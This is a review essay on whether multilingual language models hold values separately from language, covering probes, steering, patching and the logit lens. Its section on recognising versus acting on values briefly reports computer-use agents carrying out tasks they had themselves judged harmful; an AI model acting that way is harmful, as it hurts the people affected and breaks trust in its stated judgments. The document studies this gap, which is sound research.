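# Are Values and Language Separable Inside Multilingual Language Models?

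## What would it mean for values and language to be separable?

A multilingual language model reads and writes several languages using one set of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. People ask these models moral questions in dozens of languages, and some make requests the models should refuse, but most safety testing is done in English. Whether the results apply to other languages depends on whether the model has one set of values that it uses in every language or a somewhat different set for each. Researchers can investigate this with tools from interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

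In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave a language model a story about a young man whose girlfriend of six months, a recovering addict, is pregnant. His wealthy parents refuse to support her financially unless she first takes a paternity test. When the story was in English, the model's response condemned the parents' ultimatum, but when the same model was given a standard Chinese translation, its response sided with the parents.

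The difference could arise at several points. The model may pick up different facts or connotations from the Chinese text. It may pick up the same facts but weigh them by a different standard of fairness. It may use the same standard in both languages but have a higher threshold for condemning anyone in Chinese. Or the two runs may not differ until the model starts to write out its reasoning, which is why Li and his co-authors vary the language of the question separately from the reasoning language. All of these produce the same visible result, one verdict against the parents and one for them.

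### Hidden states, directions and the tools for reading them

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state, also called its activation. The small Qwen model that Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, studied has 24 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 2,048 numbers. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the work of layer $j$ on token $i$ as

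$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\big(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\big).$$

Each layer computes an update ($f_j$) from the token and everything before it, then adds that update to the token's hidden state. Because layers add to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, information that enters at an early layer can remain in the final hidden state, which the model uses to choose the next token.

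A list of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a direction in that space may correspond to a property of the text. The textbook case comes from word representations: the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so that step works as a direction for gender. The usual way to find a direction for a value is the difference of means. Researchers collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it, run both through the model, average the hidden states of each group, and subtract:

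$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}.$$

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, use matched pairs to find a direction for harmfulness. For example, they pair a request for a tutorial on making breakfast with a request for one on making a bomb. Subtracting one group's representations from the other's cancels whatever the two groups share, including politeness, grammar and language. The method depends on this cancellation, which also creates a problem discussed below.

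A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property off the hidden states. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses the standard kind, which computes the probability that a prompt is unsafe as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $w$ is a direction, $w \cdot h$ measures how far the hidden state lies along it, $b$ is an offset that sets the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe", and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

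Probes only read hidden states, whereas steering changes them. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state and observes how the output changes. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, scale the difference of means to length 1 to get $v$, then set $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. A careful experimenter repeats this with a random direction of the same size, since a large enough push in any direction may disturb a model. Activation patching is the other common intervention. The researcher runs the model on two texts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the same layer of the second, and checks which features of the first text appear in the second answer.

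All of this assumes that the property lies along a direction, and some properties do not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. It also describes a model trained on the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a direction, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The model did have a direction, but for a slightly different feature from the one the researchers first had in mind. A probe for "fairness" in Swahili could fail for the same reason. Lee, Canby and colleagues conclude that a claim about directions has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of texts. This applies to any claim that a model has one fairness direction for all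 languages.

### Recognising a value and acting on it

Value recognition is a model's ability to tell, for example, a fair act from an unfair one. Value disposition is what the model itself favours, recommends or refuses. A model can recognise that an act is unfair and still recommend it, and much of the evidence in this field concerns only recognition.

To predict human writing, a model has to learn what people mean by "honest" or "cruel". But knowing what honesty means gives it no particular reason to be honest. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants this point while stressing that such concepts appear early in training.

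Experiments show that the gap between what models judge and what they do can be wide. *SEAM* (2026) tests computer-use agents, models that operate websites and programs on a user's behalf. When asked only for a judgment and allowed to reason first, the models said to stop on 90 to 97% of the harmful tasks, against 9 to 15% of harmless versions of the same tasks. Yet the agents went on to carry out tasks they had judged harmful. Asking for the judgment again just before the final click lowered the rate of harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports a milder version in six models. One of them rejected the value of social power in a scenario about health in Nigeria, then picked the action that expressed it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) finds only a modest match between answers to a values questionnaire and choices in concrete scenarios,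 for both humans and models.

The same gap exists in the hidden states. Lee and colleagues distinguish between a property being readable from a hidden state and later layers using it to produce the output, two claims that the literature often conflates. A probe can only provide evidence that the property is readable. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own moral probes, which are almost perfectly accurate.

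A model could therefore recognise unfairness equally well in English and Chinese, along the same direction, and still advise against it only in English. To learn about disposition, an experimenter has to look at what the model chooses. The 2026 study of Chinese social values by Xu and colleagues takes a step towards this by offering the model two courses of action in a dilemma and recording which one it picks, instead of asking whether it agrees with a principle. But the direction still comes from hidden states that the model forms while processing the two options, so it initially reflects recognition. Only the effect of steering on the model's choices links it to disposition.

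### A formal statement

Two properties are separable when either can change inside the model without changing the other. Dumas and colleagues give this a precise form for ordinary concepts such as "book" or "lemon", and the same form serves for values. Suppose that a hidden state is a sum,

$$h = z_V + z_L, \qquad z_V \in U, \quad z_L \in U^{\perp},$$

where $z_V$ carries the value-related content, $z_L$ carries the language, and $U$ and $U^{\perp}$ are two parts of the space at right angles to each other. Then one can swap the Chinese $z_L$ for the English one and leave $z_V$ untouched, or the reverse. If no such split exists, changing the language means changing the value content with it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) works with a similar division, into a subspace that holds a concept and an orthogonal one that holds everything else.

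The formula combines two conditions. The first is additivity, meaning that Chinese contributes the same $z_L$ whatever the moral content of the text. The second is that this contribution has no component along the value direction. If additivity holds but the second condition fails, every Chinese text's value score shifts by the same offset. A difference of means cannot reveal this offset, because it is present in both groups and cancels in the subtraction. The English and Chinese directions are then identical, but the scores along them differ. If additivity fails, the value content takes a different form in each language, and the directions can differ.

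Work on causality offers a related definition. Two concepts are causally separable, in the original sense restated in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), when every combination of the values they can take makes sense. Fairness and language meet this definition because both fair and unfair acts can be described in Chinese or English. "Written in French" and "written in a Germanic language" do not, since French is not a Germanic language and both can't be true of the same text. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that intervening to change one concept must not affect the distribution of the other. The representations of such concepts should be at roughly right angles when the measure of angle corrects for correlations between the coordinates of the space.

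A value direction at right angles to a language direction is only weak evidence that the two are separable, and Marinov and colleagues warn against relying on it. In a space of thousands of dimensions, nearly any two random vectors are close to perpendicular. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.02 in size, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means parallel. Finding the English and Chinese fairness directions nearly parallel is much stronger evidence that something is shared, since chance almost never produces it. However, zero is not always the right baseline. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, directions for different moral concepts have an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, against 0.013 for a set of unrelated non-moral concepts. A cosine of 0.3 between English fairness and Chinese fairness might therefore mean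 only that both directions encode morality in general, or merely strong emotion.

### Five tests

Researchers have tried to establish separability in ways that demand more and more of the model.

The least demanding test of separability is to fit a probe on English texts and apply it unchanged to Chinese ones. In 2024, Xu and colleagues scored pairs of texts, one with a given property and one without, along a value direction and counted how often the text with the property scored higher. They considered a transfer successful only if a direction found in one language did at least as well in another as that language's own direction. This is a reasonable standard for the direction, but it can't detect a constant offset between languages, which raises or lowers both scores in a pair equally. A probe with a fixed cut-off, like the one in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*,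 does detect such an offset, unless the experimenter has first subtracted each language's average.

A probe can also work well with a direction that is quite wrong. If fair and unfair Chinese texts lie four standard deviations apart along the Chinese direction, a probe along that direction with its cut-off halfway between them gets about 98% right. An English direction 60 degrees away captures half of that separation, and a probe along it with a cut-off at the new midpoint still gets about 84% right, which many papers would report as successful transfer. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the general point for image models that a classifier's ability to separate two classes does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating them.

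Hence the next test, which compares the directions themselves by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_{\text{EN}} \cdot v_{\text{ZH}}}{\lVert v_{\text{EN}}\rVert \, \lVert v_{\text{ZH}}\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 means that English and Chinese share a line through the space, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that line.

Intervention can test whether values and language are separable. If they are, steering a model that is answering in Chinese along a value direction should change its verdict but not its language, and steering it along a language direction should do the reverse. Patching experiments have shown this kind of separation for the meanings of single words. Srivastav reports an example closer to values, where steering switched a Llama model's refusal of a harmful request from Spanish to English and it remained a refusal. One example shows that this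 can happen but gives little evidence of how often. It also covers only one direction, and a full test would also check whether steering towards refusal preserves the language.

In steering, the experimenter chooses the layer, direction and strength, and may find a setting that works in the experiment but matters little outside it. Researchers can avoid these choices by training a model on a value in one language and testing whether its behaviour changes in others. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The study used statements from English-language party manifestos to push models to the left or right, then measured their opinions in other languages. If the change spreads, the languages must share some mechanism that shapes the output, wherever in the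 model it is.

The last test is whether the model gives the same answers in every language. This test matters most to users and is the hardest to pass in practice, but a model that passes it may still fail the others. For example, a model could have entirely separate English and Chinese values and still give matching answers because its developers trained both to the same standard. A model could also pass every other test and fail this one, as simple arithmetic shows.

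### The same direction, a different verdict

Suppose a model condemns an act when its score exceeds 1, where the score is how far the hidden state lies along a direction $v$ of length 1. In English, the parents' ultimatum scores 1.2, so the model condemns it. In Chinese, the model uses the same direction but adds an offset of −0.4, so the ultimatum scores 0.8 and the model does not condemn it. A probe comparing pairs would still transfer perfectly between the two languages, and the cosine between their directions would be exactly 1.

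Suppose a developer pushes the hidden state by 0.3 along $v$. If the two languages share this direction, the Chinese score also changes by 0.3. If Chinese instead used a direction at 60 degrees to the English one, the Chinese score would change by only half as much, $0.3 \cos 60^\circ = 0.15$.

| Case | Calculation | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 1.2 | condemns |
| Chinese, shared direction | 1.2 − 0.4 | 0.8 | does not condemn |
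| Chinese after the push, shared direction | 0.8 + 0.3 | 1.1 | condemns |
| Chinese after the push, directions 60° apart | 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.95 | does not condemn |

Crossing the threshold in Chinese takes 0.2 of the 0.3, so the push succeeds only at angles below about 48 degrees. A partly shared direction can therefore look like full transfer or no transfer, depending on how close the act was to the threshold.

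The successful push changes which acts the model judges differently in the two languages, but it does not remove the disagreement. Before the push, the model's judgments differed for every act with an English score between 1 and 1.4. If the developer applies the push in both languages, they differ for every act that originally scored between 0.7 and 1.1 in English. The model now judges the parents' ultimatum the same way in both languages, but an act that originally scored 0.9 in English, which it used to let pass in both, is now condemned in English (1.2) and not in Chinese (0.8). Moving both languages' scores by the same amount cannot close the gap between them. Only a change specific to one language can do that, so the model can give different answers even when the languages share a direction and the push transfers in full.

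Real models are more complicated, because more layers follow the one that receives the push. In *PRISM* (2026), which steers models that call software tools, transfer was strongest between the languages whose directions were best aligned and weakest between those whose directions were least aligned. But the model with the best-aligned directions overall showed the smallest effects. The angle between directions helps predict which languages will respond most within one model, but is much less useful for predicting how strongly a different model will respond.

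Such offsets do seem to occur. Li and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the verdicts of nine models and found that the language conditions changed the baseline severity of judgment but left the ranking of moral considerations largely the same. They call this calibration drift, as opposed to value drift. Their evidence comes from verdicts, so it doesn't show at which layer the shift occurs, and an average over hundreds of dilemmas can hide exceptions. The paternity test may be one, since their analysis found that the English verdict relied on equality and the Chinese one on loyalty.

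## Do models represent ordinary concepts independently of language?

An offset between English and Chinese verdicts is meaningful only if the two versions of a story produce comparable hidden states. If a model stored "girlfriend" and "money" in unrelated forms for Chinese and English, it would make little sense to ask whether it had a single notion of fairness. Most research on this question uses nouns such as "book" and "lemon" because they have agreed translations that experimenters can check results against.

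### Copying hidden states between translations

Dumas and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Their prompts list five words with their translations and then a sixth word without one. A French-to-Chinese prompt might end with the French word for lemon, the label "中文" ("Chinese") and an opening quotation mark. The model should then write the Chinese word for lemon. The quotation mark is the last token, so the answer depends on its final hidden state.

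They ran two such prompts side by side. One asked for "book" in Italian, given the German word, and the other asked for "lemon" in Chinese, given the French word. At one chosen layer, they copied the last token's hidden state from the book run into the lemon run and let the lemon run finish. The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copy | Answer of the lemon run | What the copied state already contained |
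|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese | neither the output language nor the concept |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian ("limone") | the output language |
| about 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian ("libro") | the output language and the concept |

A copy at layer 5 has no effect because the later layers still get the task from the French and Chinese words in the prompt. A copy at layer 14 carries over that the answer should be in Italian, but not yet which word it should be, so the later layers take the word from the lemon prompt. The averages cover 200 pairs of prompts. In a control, the source prompt had the same layout but mixed languages and words at random, so it posed no solvable task. Copying from it at layers 0 to 11 did no harm either. In those layers, the quotation mark's hidden state seems to hold little more than the information that an answer goes there.

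Dumas and colleagues point out that two different mechanisms could produce the same table, so "limone" is not enough to show separability, even though the language has changed and the concept has not. On the independence hypothesis, the model works out the output language, then identifies a concept that isn't tied to any language, and its last layers turn that concept into an Italian word. On the entanglement hypothesis, all concepts are tied to a language, so the model identifies the German version of "book" and applies a mapping from German to Italian. For ten languages, independence needs 10 output procedures, one per language, while entanglement needs 90, one for every ordered pair.

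### Averaging a concept over five languages

To decide between the two hypotheses, the experimenters moved the copy from the final quotation mark to the last token of the word the model has to translate. They also copied at every layer from the chosen layer upwards. The French-to-Chinese run now produced the Chinese word for "book". This was the one combination missing from the table above, and both hypotheses allow it.

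They disagree about what happens to an average. The experimenters wrote five source prompts for the same concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. They averaged the five hidden states and inserted the result into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_L$, the average is

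$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_i = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{L_i}.$$

If concepts are separate from languages, averaging a concept's representations across the five source languages should blur the language parts and preserve the shared concept, $z_C$. If concepts are entangled with languages, there is no common $z_C$, and the average is a mixture of five different things that the model has no way to translate. The probability of the correct Chinese word should then drop, but it rose above the level obtained from a single source language.

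Averaging over five different word lists for the same German–Italian pair brought no such gain, so the variety of languages must be responsible. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. The layer pattern was less clear in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, where the "limone" stage was smaller. This suggests that these models work out the language and the concept in overlapping layers. The averaged states also worked outside translation. When they were inserted into a prompt for a dictionary definition, the model wrote definitions at least comparable to those it wrote when given the word itself.

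This is good evidence against entanglement, but the improvement doesn't quite fit the simplest version of independence. According to the formula, averaging leaves $z_C$ unchanged, so the translation shouldn't get better. The natural explanation is that each language's version of the concept contains a shared part plus its own deviation. If the deviations are unrelated to one another, averaging five of them shrinks their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2, while the shared part stays the same. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote. On this account, the German and Russian versions of a concept are similar but not identical.

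Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, read the answers by hand and found that some of the apparent improvement after patching came from the model choosing a different sense of a noun, or translating a word that looks like one in another language instead of copying it, rather than from better translation. Their model made mistakes with such look-alikes. Asked to translate the French "coin" ("corner") into English, it copied "coin", and it translated "pécheur" ("sinner") as "fisherman", which is "pêcheur" in French. These findings don't support entanglement, since an incoherent average could hardly produce the right sense, but they make the size of the gain a poor measure of how much the languages share.

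The same paper is also the most thorough replication so far. Earlier experiments used about 100 easily pictured concepts. Körner and colleagues used 398 nouns with human translations and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right. They tested 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small European model, from across its training, and ran additional experiments on Apertus 8B and OLMo-2 7B. In EuroLLM, concepts averaged across other languages produced translations at least as accurate as ordinary ones for most language pairs, from early in training on. This suggests that a model does not first learn a separate set of concepts for each language and then merge them.

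How well a language connects to the shared concepts depends on how much of the training data is in that language. EuroLLM mostly failed to translate words to or from Swahili and Welsh, which its training data did not include. The data did not include Cantonese either, but the model handled it well, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin.

### The logit lens and the detour through English

A shared concept may still lie nearer to one language than to others. To find out, researchers often use the logit lens, which relies on the way a model chooses its next word. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $U$ that has one row for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Nothing prevents an experimenter from doing this sooner. Applied to the hidden state after layer $j$, the lens gives

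$$P_j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U h^{(j)}\big),$$

the probabilities that the model would assign to each next token if it had to stop at that layer.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to three sizes of Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the kind of translation prompt that Dumas and colleagues later adopted, as well as prompts for repeating a word or filling a gap in a sentence. In one example, the model has to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, and the prompt contains no English. The lens gives nothing sensible in the early layers, then "flower", and only near the end the correct answer, "花".

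The pattern held across model sizes for translation and gap-filling. When the 80-layer version of Llama 2 translated into Chinese, the lens's probability was spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary up to layer 40. It was concentrated on the English word from layer 41 to layer 70, and on the Chinese word in the last ten layers. When the model had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese token rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization plays a part, because their Chinese words were single tokens, while most of their Russian words, for example, were not.

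Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers hold concepts rather than words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on much more English. They don't conclude that the model translates the question into English, answers it, and translates back, because of a second measurement. The lens detects only the part of a hidden state that affects the choice of the next token, so they measured how closely the hidden states align with the token directions, compared with how closely the token directions align with one another. The figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. Throughout the "English" layers, most of the hidden state therefore pointed in directions that the lens doesn't detect.

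### Does a model think in English?

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the stronger claim that models make their key decisions in a space centred on English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the lens before the word itself. For Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B but only 41% in Aya-23-35B, which has more varied training data. The English equivalent often appeared first for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama 3.1, at least, it mostly did not for grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

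Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic, such as animals, while the models wrote in a language other than English. Vectors from English text worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers reason that if the space were universal, vectors from every language would work about equally well.

That inference seems premature. Vectors from different languages would work equally well only if each gave an equally accurate estimate of the shared direction. A model trained mostly on English probably represents concepts most cleanly in English, so an English vector could be the best estimate of a direction shared across languages. Schut and colleagues' own results fit this reading fairly well. Vectors for the same topic from different languages were quite similar, though each also had a language-specific component. When the researchers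 blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch, accuracy stayed roughly between that of the two languages, as one would expect if "Ottawa" were common to both.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, explain the English bias without treating English as essential. They borrow the idea from a neuroscience theory that a region of the brain combines meanings from sight, hearing and the other senses. In a language model, the hub would be a shared space in the middle layers, where inputs with similar meanings lie close together whether they are Chinese, English, computer code or pictures. The dominant training language only supplies the nearest labels for what is in this space.

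If so, changing the dominant language should change the labels. When Llama 3, which is mostly English, processed Chinese Wikipedia text, its hidden states were closer to English tokens from layer 17 to layer 31, as Wendler and colleagues would expect. When Baichuan-2, a mostly Chinese model, processed English text, its hidden states were closer to Chinese tokens in some layers. BLOOM, whose training data is more balanced, had no clear intermediate language, and the lens mostly returned meaningless symbols. Yet in BLOOM too, an English sentence and its Chinese translation had more similar hidden states than two unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. A model can evidently share meanings between languages without giving them English labels.

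Wu and colleagues also used steering to test the hub. Adding the difference between Llama 3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" made its Spanish and Chinese text more positive, about as effectively as the Spanish or Chinese word pairs did. Unlike Schut and colleagues, they found no consistent advantage for English. But Schut and colleagues counted steering as successful when it got a particular word into a sentence, which may need more precision than setting the tone of a text.

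A comparison between existing models can't isolate the effect of English, because Baichuan and BLOOM differ from Llama in much else. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, therefore trained small models of their own on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 20% to 90% and trained one further model with no English at all. They then broke the models' activity down into features, components that each respond to something recognisable in the text, and asked how evenly each feature fired across languages:

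$$H = -\sum_{l} p_l \log p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language $l$. A feature that fires only on Arabic scores 0, and one that fires equally on all languages gets the highest score. In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output, whatever the share of English. The model without English showed the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. Models with only four layers did not, so some depth seems necessary.

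The lens itself may also overstate the role of English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared it with a method that ignores output words and identifies which language's typical hidden states a given state most resembles. On the same hidden states, the lens leaned towards English and the other method towards the languages of the task. The two differed most in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model tested, both found little English. A version of the lens that corrects for differences between layers also finds less English, but it is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may erase the traces of English it is meant to detect. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for that reason.

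The lens may partly be picking up a default to English output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) examines a model going from English to Norwegian Nynorsk. English function words, such as "the" and "of", rise from about 1% of the probability at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fall to 3% by layer 33. Function words carry little of a sentence's meaning, so this looks more like a preference for English output that later layers override than a translation into English. With Russian as the target, Cyrillic tokens stay at 5 to 10% through layer 23 and reach 97% by layer 33. Activation patching and the lens both place the start of the default at the same depth.

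These results suggest that languages share a concept space, which lies closer to English in models trained mostly on English. "Models think in English" is a fair summary of what the logit lens shows in Llama 2, but it is a poor description of BLOOM, Apertus or the model that had never seen English. Even a shared space could carry English connotations into other languages if its concepts lie closest to their English versions. Wendler and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

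### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The model used the same core features in all three languages. One group of features represented smallness and another represented the request for an opposite, and together they activated features for largeness. Other features were language-specific. Some tracked the language of the quotation and, together with language-specific output features, led the model to write "large", "grand" or "大".

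The researchers then changed each part separately. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. When they replaced the early features that detect the language, the model answered the same question in a different language. This comes close to the two-way test of separability, but for only one very simple question.

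The interventions had to be strong. The synonym features needed about six times their normal activation, although the interventions began to work at a similar strength in all three languages. The languages also overlapped only partly. Of 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams of the computation. The shared features for largeness often favoured English, pushing more strongly towards the English word than towards the French or Chinese one.

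To test whether this generalises beyond "small", the researchers took paragraphs on many topics with their French and Chinese translations, and measured what fraction of the features active on either version were active on both. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features that a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Larger models apparently separate languages less, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence for a general rule about size.

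### Facts

Translation prompts specify the output language. Completing a factual statement is closer to ordinary use, since the model has to infer the language from the text. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) studied sentences such as "The capital of France is" by copying the last token's hidden state from an English run into a run in another language.

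One experiment copied the hidden state from the English prompt "France's capital is" into a run on the Spanish for "The official language of France is". When the copy was made in the middle layers, the model often answered "París", with the Spanish accent, so it had taken the relation "capital of" from the English prompt but still answered in Spanish. Another experiment copied the hidden state from the same English prompt into the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". When the copy was made at somewhat later layers, the answer changed from the Spanish "Berlín" to the English "Berlin", so by then the hidden state also contained the output language, but not yet the answer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, then, the relation comes first, the output language second and the answer last.

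Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found, in which the language comes before the concept. But the two findings may be easier to reconcile than this suggests. In a translation prompt, the instruction is just the output language, while in a factual question it is a relation and a language. In both tasks, the last token collects the instruction before the content it applies to, such as "lemon" in a translation or the capital of Germany in a factual question. Fierro and colleagues lean towards this view, since they treat the last token's hidden state as a stored function that the model applies to the subject of the sentence.

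For separability, the order in which the relation and the language appear matters less than whether there is a stage at which one is present without the other. XGLM and EuroLLM have such a stage. mT5 has a different architecture, which processes the whole input before it generates any output. In mT5, the relation and the language reach the last token at about the same layers, and Fierro and colleagues could not tell whether they are entangled there.

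The experiment covers only facts that the model gets right, and the number of these varies widely by language. EuroLLM completed 2,332 statements correctly in English, 1,913 in Spanish and 42 in Japanese, too few for Fierro and colleagues to include Japanese in their analysis of that model. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) uses the logit lens to examine the failures. In some, the English answer appears in the middle layers but the model doesn't translate it into the target language. In others, the English answer doesn't appear either. A wrong answer in Japanese can therefore mean that the model failed to retrieve the fact, or that it retrieved the fact but failed to express it in Japanese. The same ambiguity will arise when a model gives a poor moral answer in a low-resource language.

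### From "lemon" to "fairness"

Nearly all of this evidence concerns words whose translations bilingual dictionaries agree on. Dumas and colleagues took theirs from a list of 200 words for things that can be drawn, and they note that more complex concepts may behave differently. They also did not test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Körner and colleagues used a more varied set of words, including "sinner", but tested only single nouns.

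"Fairness" and "duty" are harder cases, partly because their nearest equivalents in other languages may cover somewhat different acts, so the deviations between languages could be larger and more systematic. Averaging cancels random deviations, but if most of the chosen languages deviate in the same direction, the average will too. Translation is also a weaker test of value concepts. Someone who can translate "lemon" and describe one knows most of what there is to know about the concept, but a model could translate "fairness" perfectly into Chinese and still count different acts as fair in English and Chinese. Tests of value concepts therefore have to use descriptions of acts as well as words.

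The choice of models also limits these findings. The cleanest results come from Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and the replications on newer models mostly use small ones with open weights, because copying hidden states requires access to them. The limited evidence suggests that sharing increases with model size and with more balanced training data, so current models may well share more than Llama 2 did. But these experiments look at a next word or a short continuation. None tracks a concept through pages of written reasoning, which is how many newer models reach their answers, and where the choice of reasoning language could bring the differences back.

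## How do models represent the language itself, and can it be changed without changing the meaning?

If a hidden state is the sum of a meaning part and a language part, $z_L$, the experiments with "book" and "lemon" mostly tested the meaning part. Separability depends just as much on $z_L$, and on whether it can be changed without changing the meaning.

### Language vectors

The simplest estimate of the language part is an average. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, took sentences with translations in many languages. At each layer, they averaged a model's hidden states over all the text in language $l$, which gives $v_l$, and then subtracted the average over all languages:

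$$r_l = v_l - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{k \in L} v_k.$$

The sentences have the same meaning in every language, so the content cancels and the vector $r_l$ keeps what is distinctive about language $l$. Adding a multiple of $r_{\text{FR}} - r_{\text{DE}}$ to the hidden states is meant to produce a French answer to a German question.

Steering was meant to reduce language confusion, in which a model answers in the wrong language. Llama 3.1 8B often does this when a user writes in one language and asks for an answer in another. On one set of such questions, steering raised the share of lines in the requested language from 33% to 94%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language rose only from 17% to 25%. Many of the answers in the right language were therefore wrong, though the model might have got those questions wrong in any language.

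Steering changed Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by at most 0.4 percentage points in five languages. This is a weak test of steering, since the model only had to name an option. An earlier method, which changed only the coordinates that best identified a language, lowered Llama's accuracy on open questions by almost 12 points. Sterz and colleagues suspect that such partial edits produce hidden states unlike any the later layers normally receive.

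Even this steering method can change the content of an answer along with its language. When asked in German to name the star closest to Earth and to answer in French, Llama named Proxima Centauri, in German. With steering, it answered in French and correctly named the Sun.

### Language-specific neurons

An older approach is to look for individual neurons, the units inside a layer, that respond mainly to one or two languages. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how often each neuron was active on Wikipedia text in different languages and computed the entropy of those frequencies, much as Harrasse and colleagues later did for features. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those rarely active in any language. In the largest Llama 2, this gave about 23,000 neurons. Most languages had between 5,000 and 6,000, but English had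 only 836, perhaps because it is the model's default and needs few dedicated neurons.

Most of these neurons are in the model's first few and last few layers. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have over 1,000 each.

Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. One answer, about climbing Everest, became a mixture of traditional Chinese characters and English. The lower rating could mean either that the model lost the content or that it lost only the ability to express it in Chinese.

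Switching neurons on did less damage than switching them off. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to the level they usually reach on Indonesian text, the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%. The quality rating barely changed, going from 4.16 to 4.28.

Some neurons labeled "language-specific" serve more than one language. Switching off the French neurons lowered the rating for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, and about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method counts a neuron as specific to several languages if its entropy is low enough.

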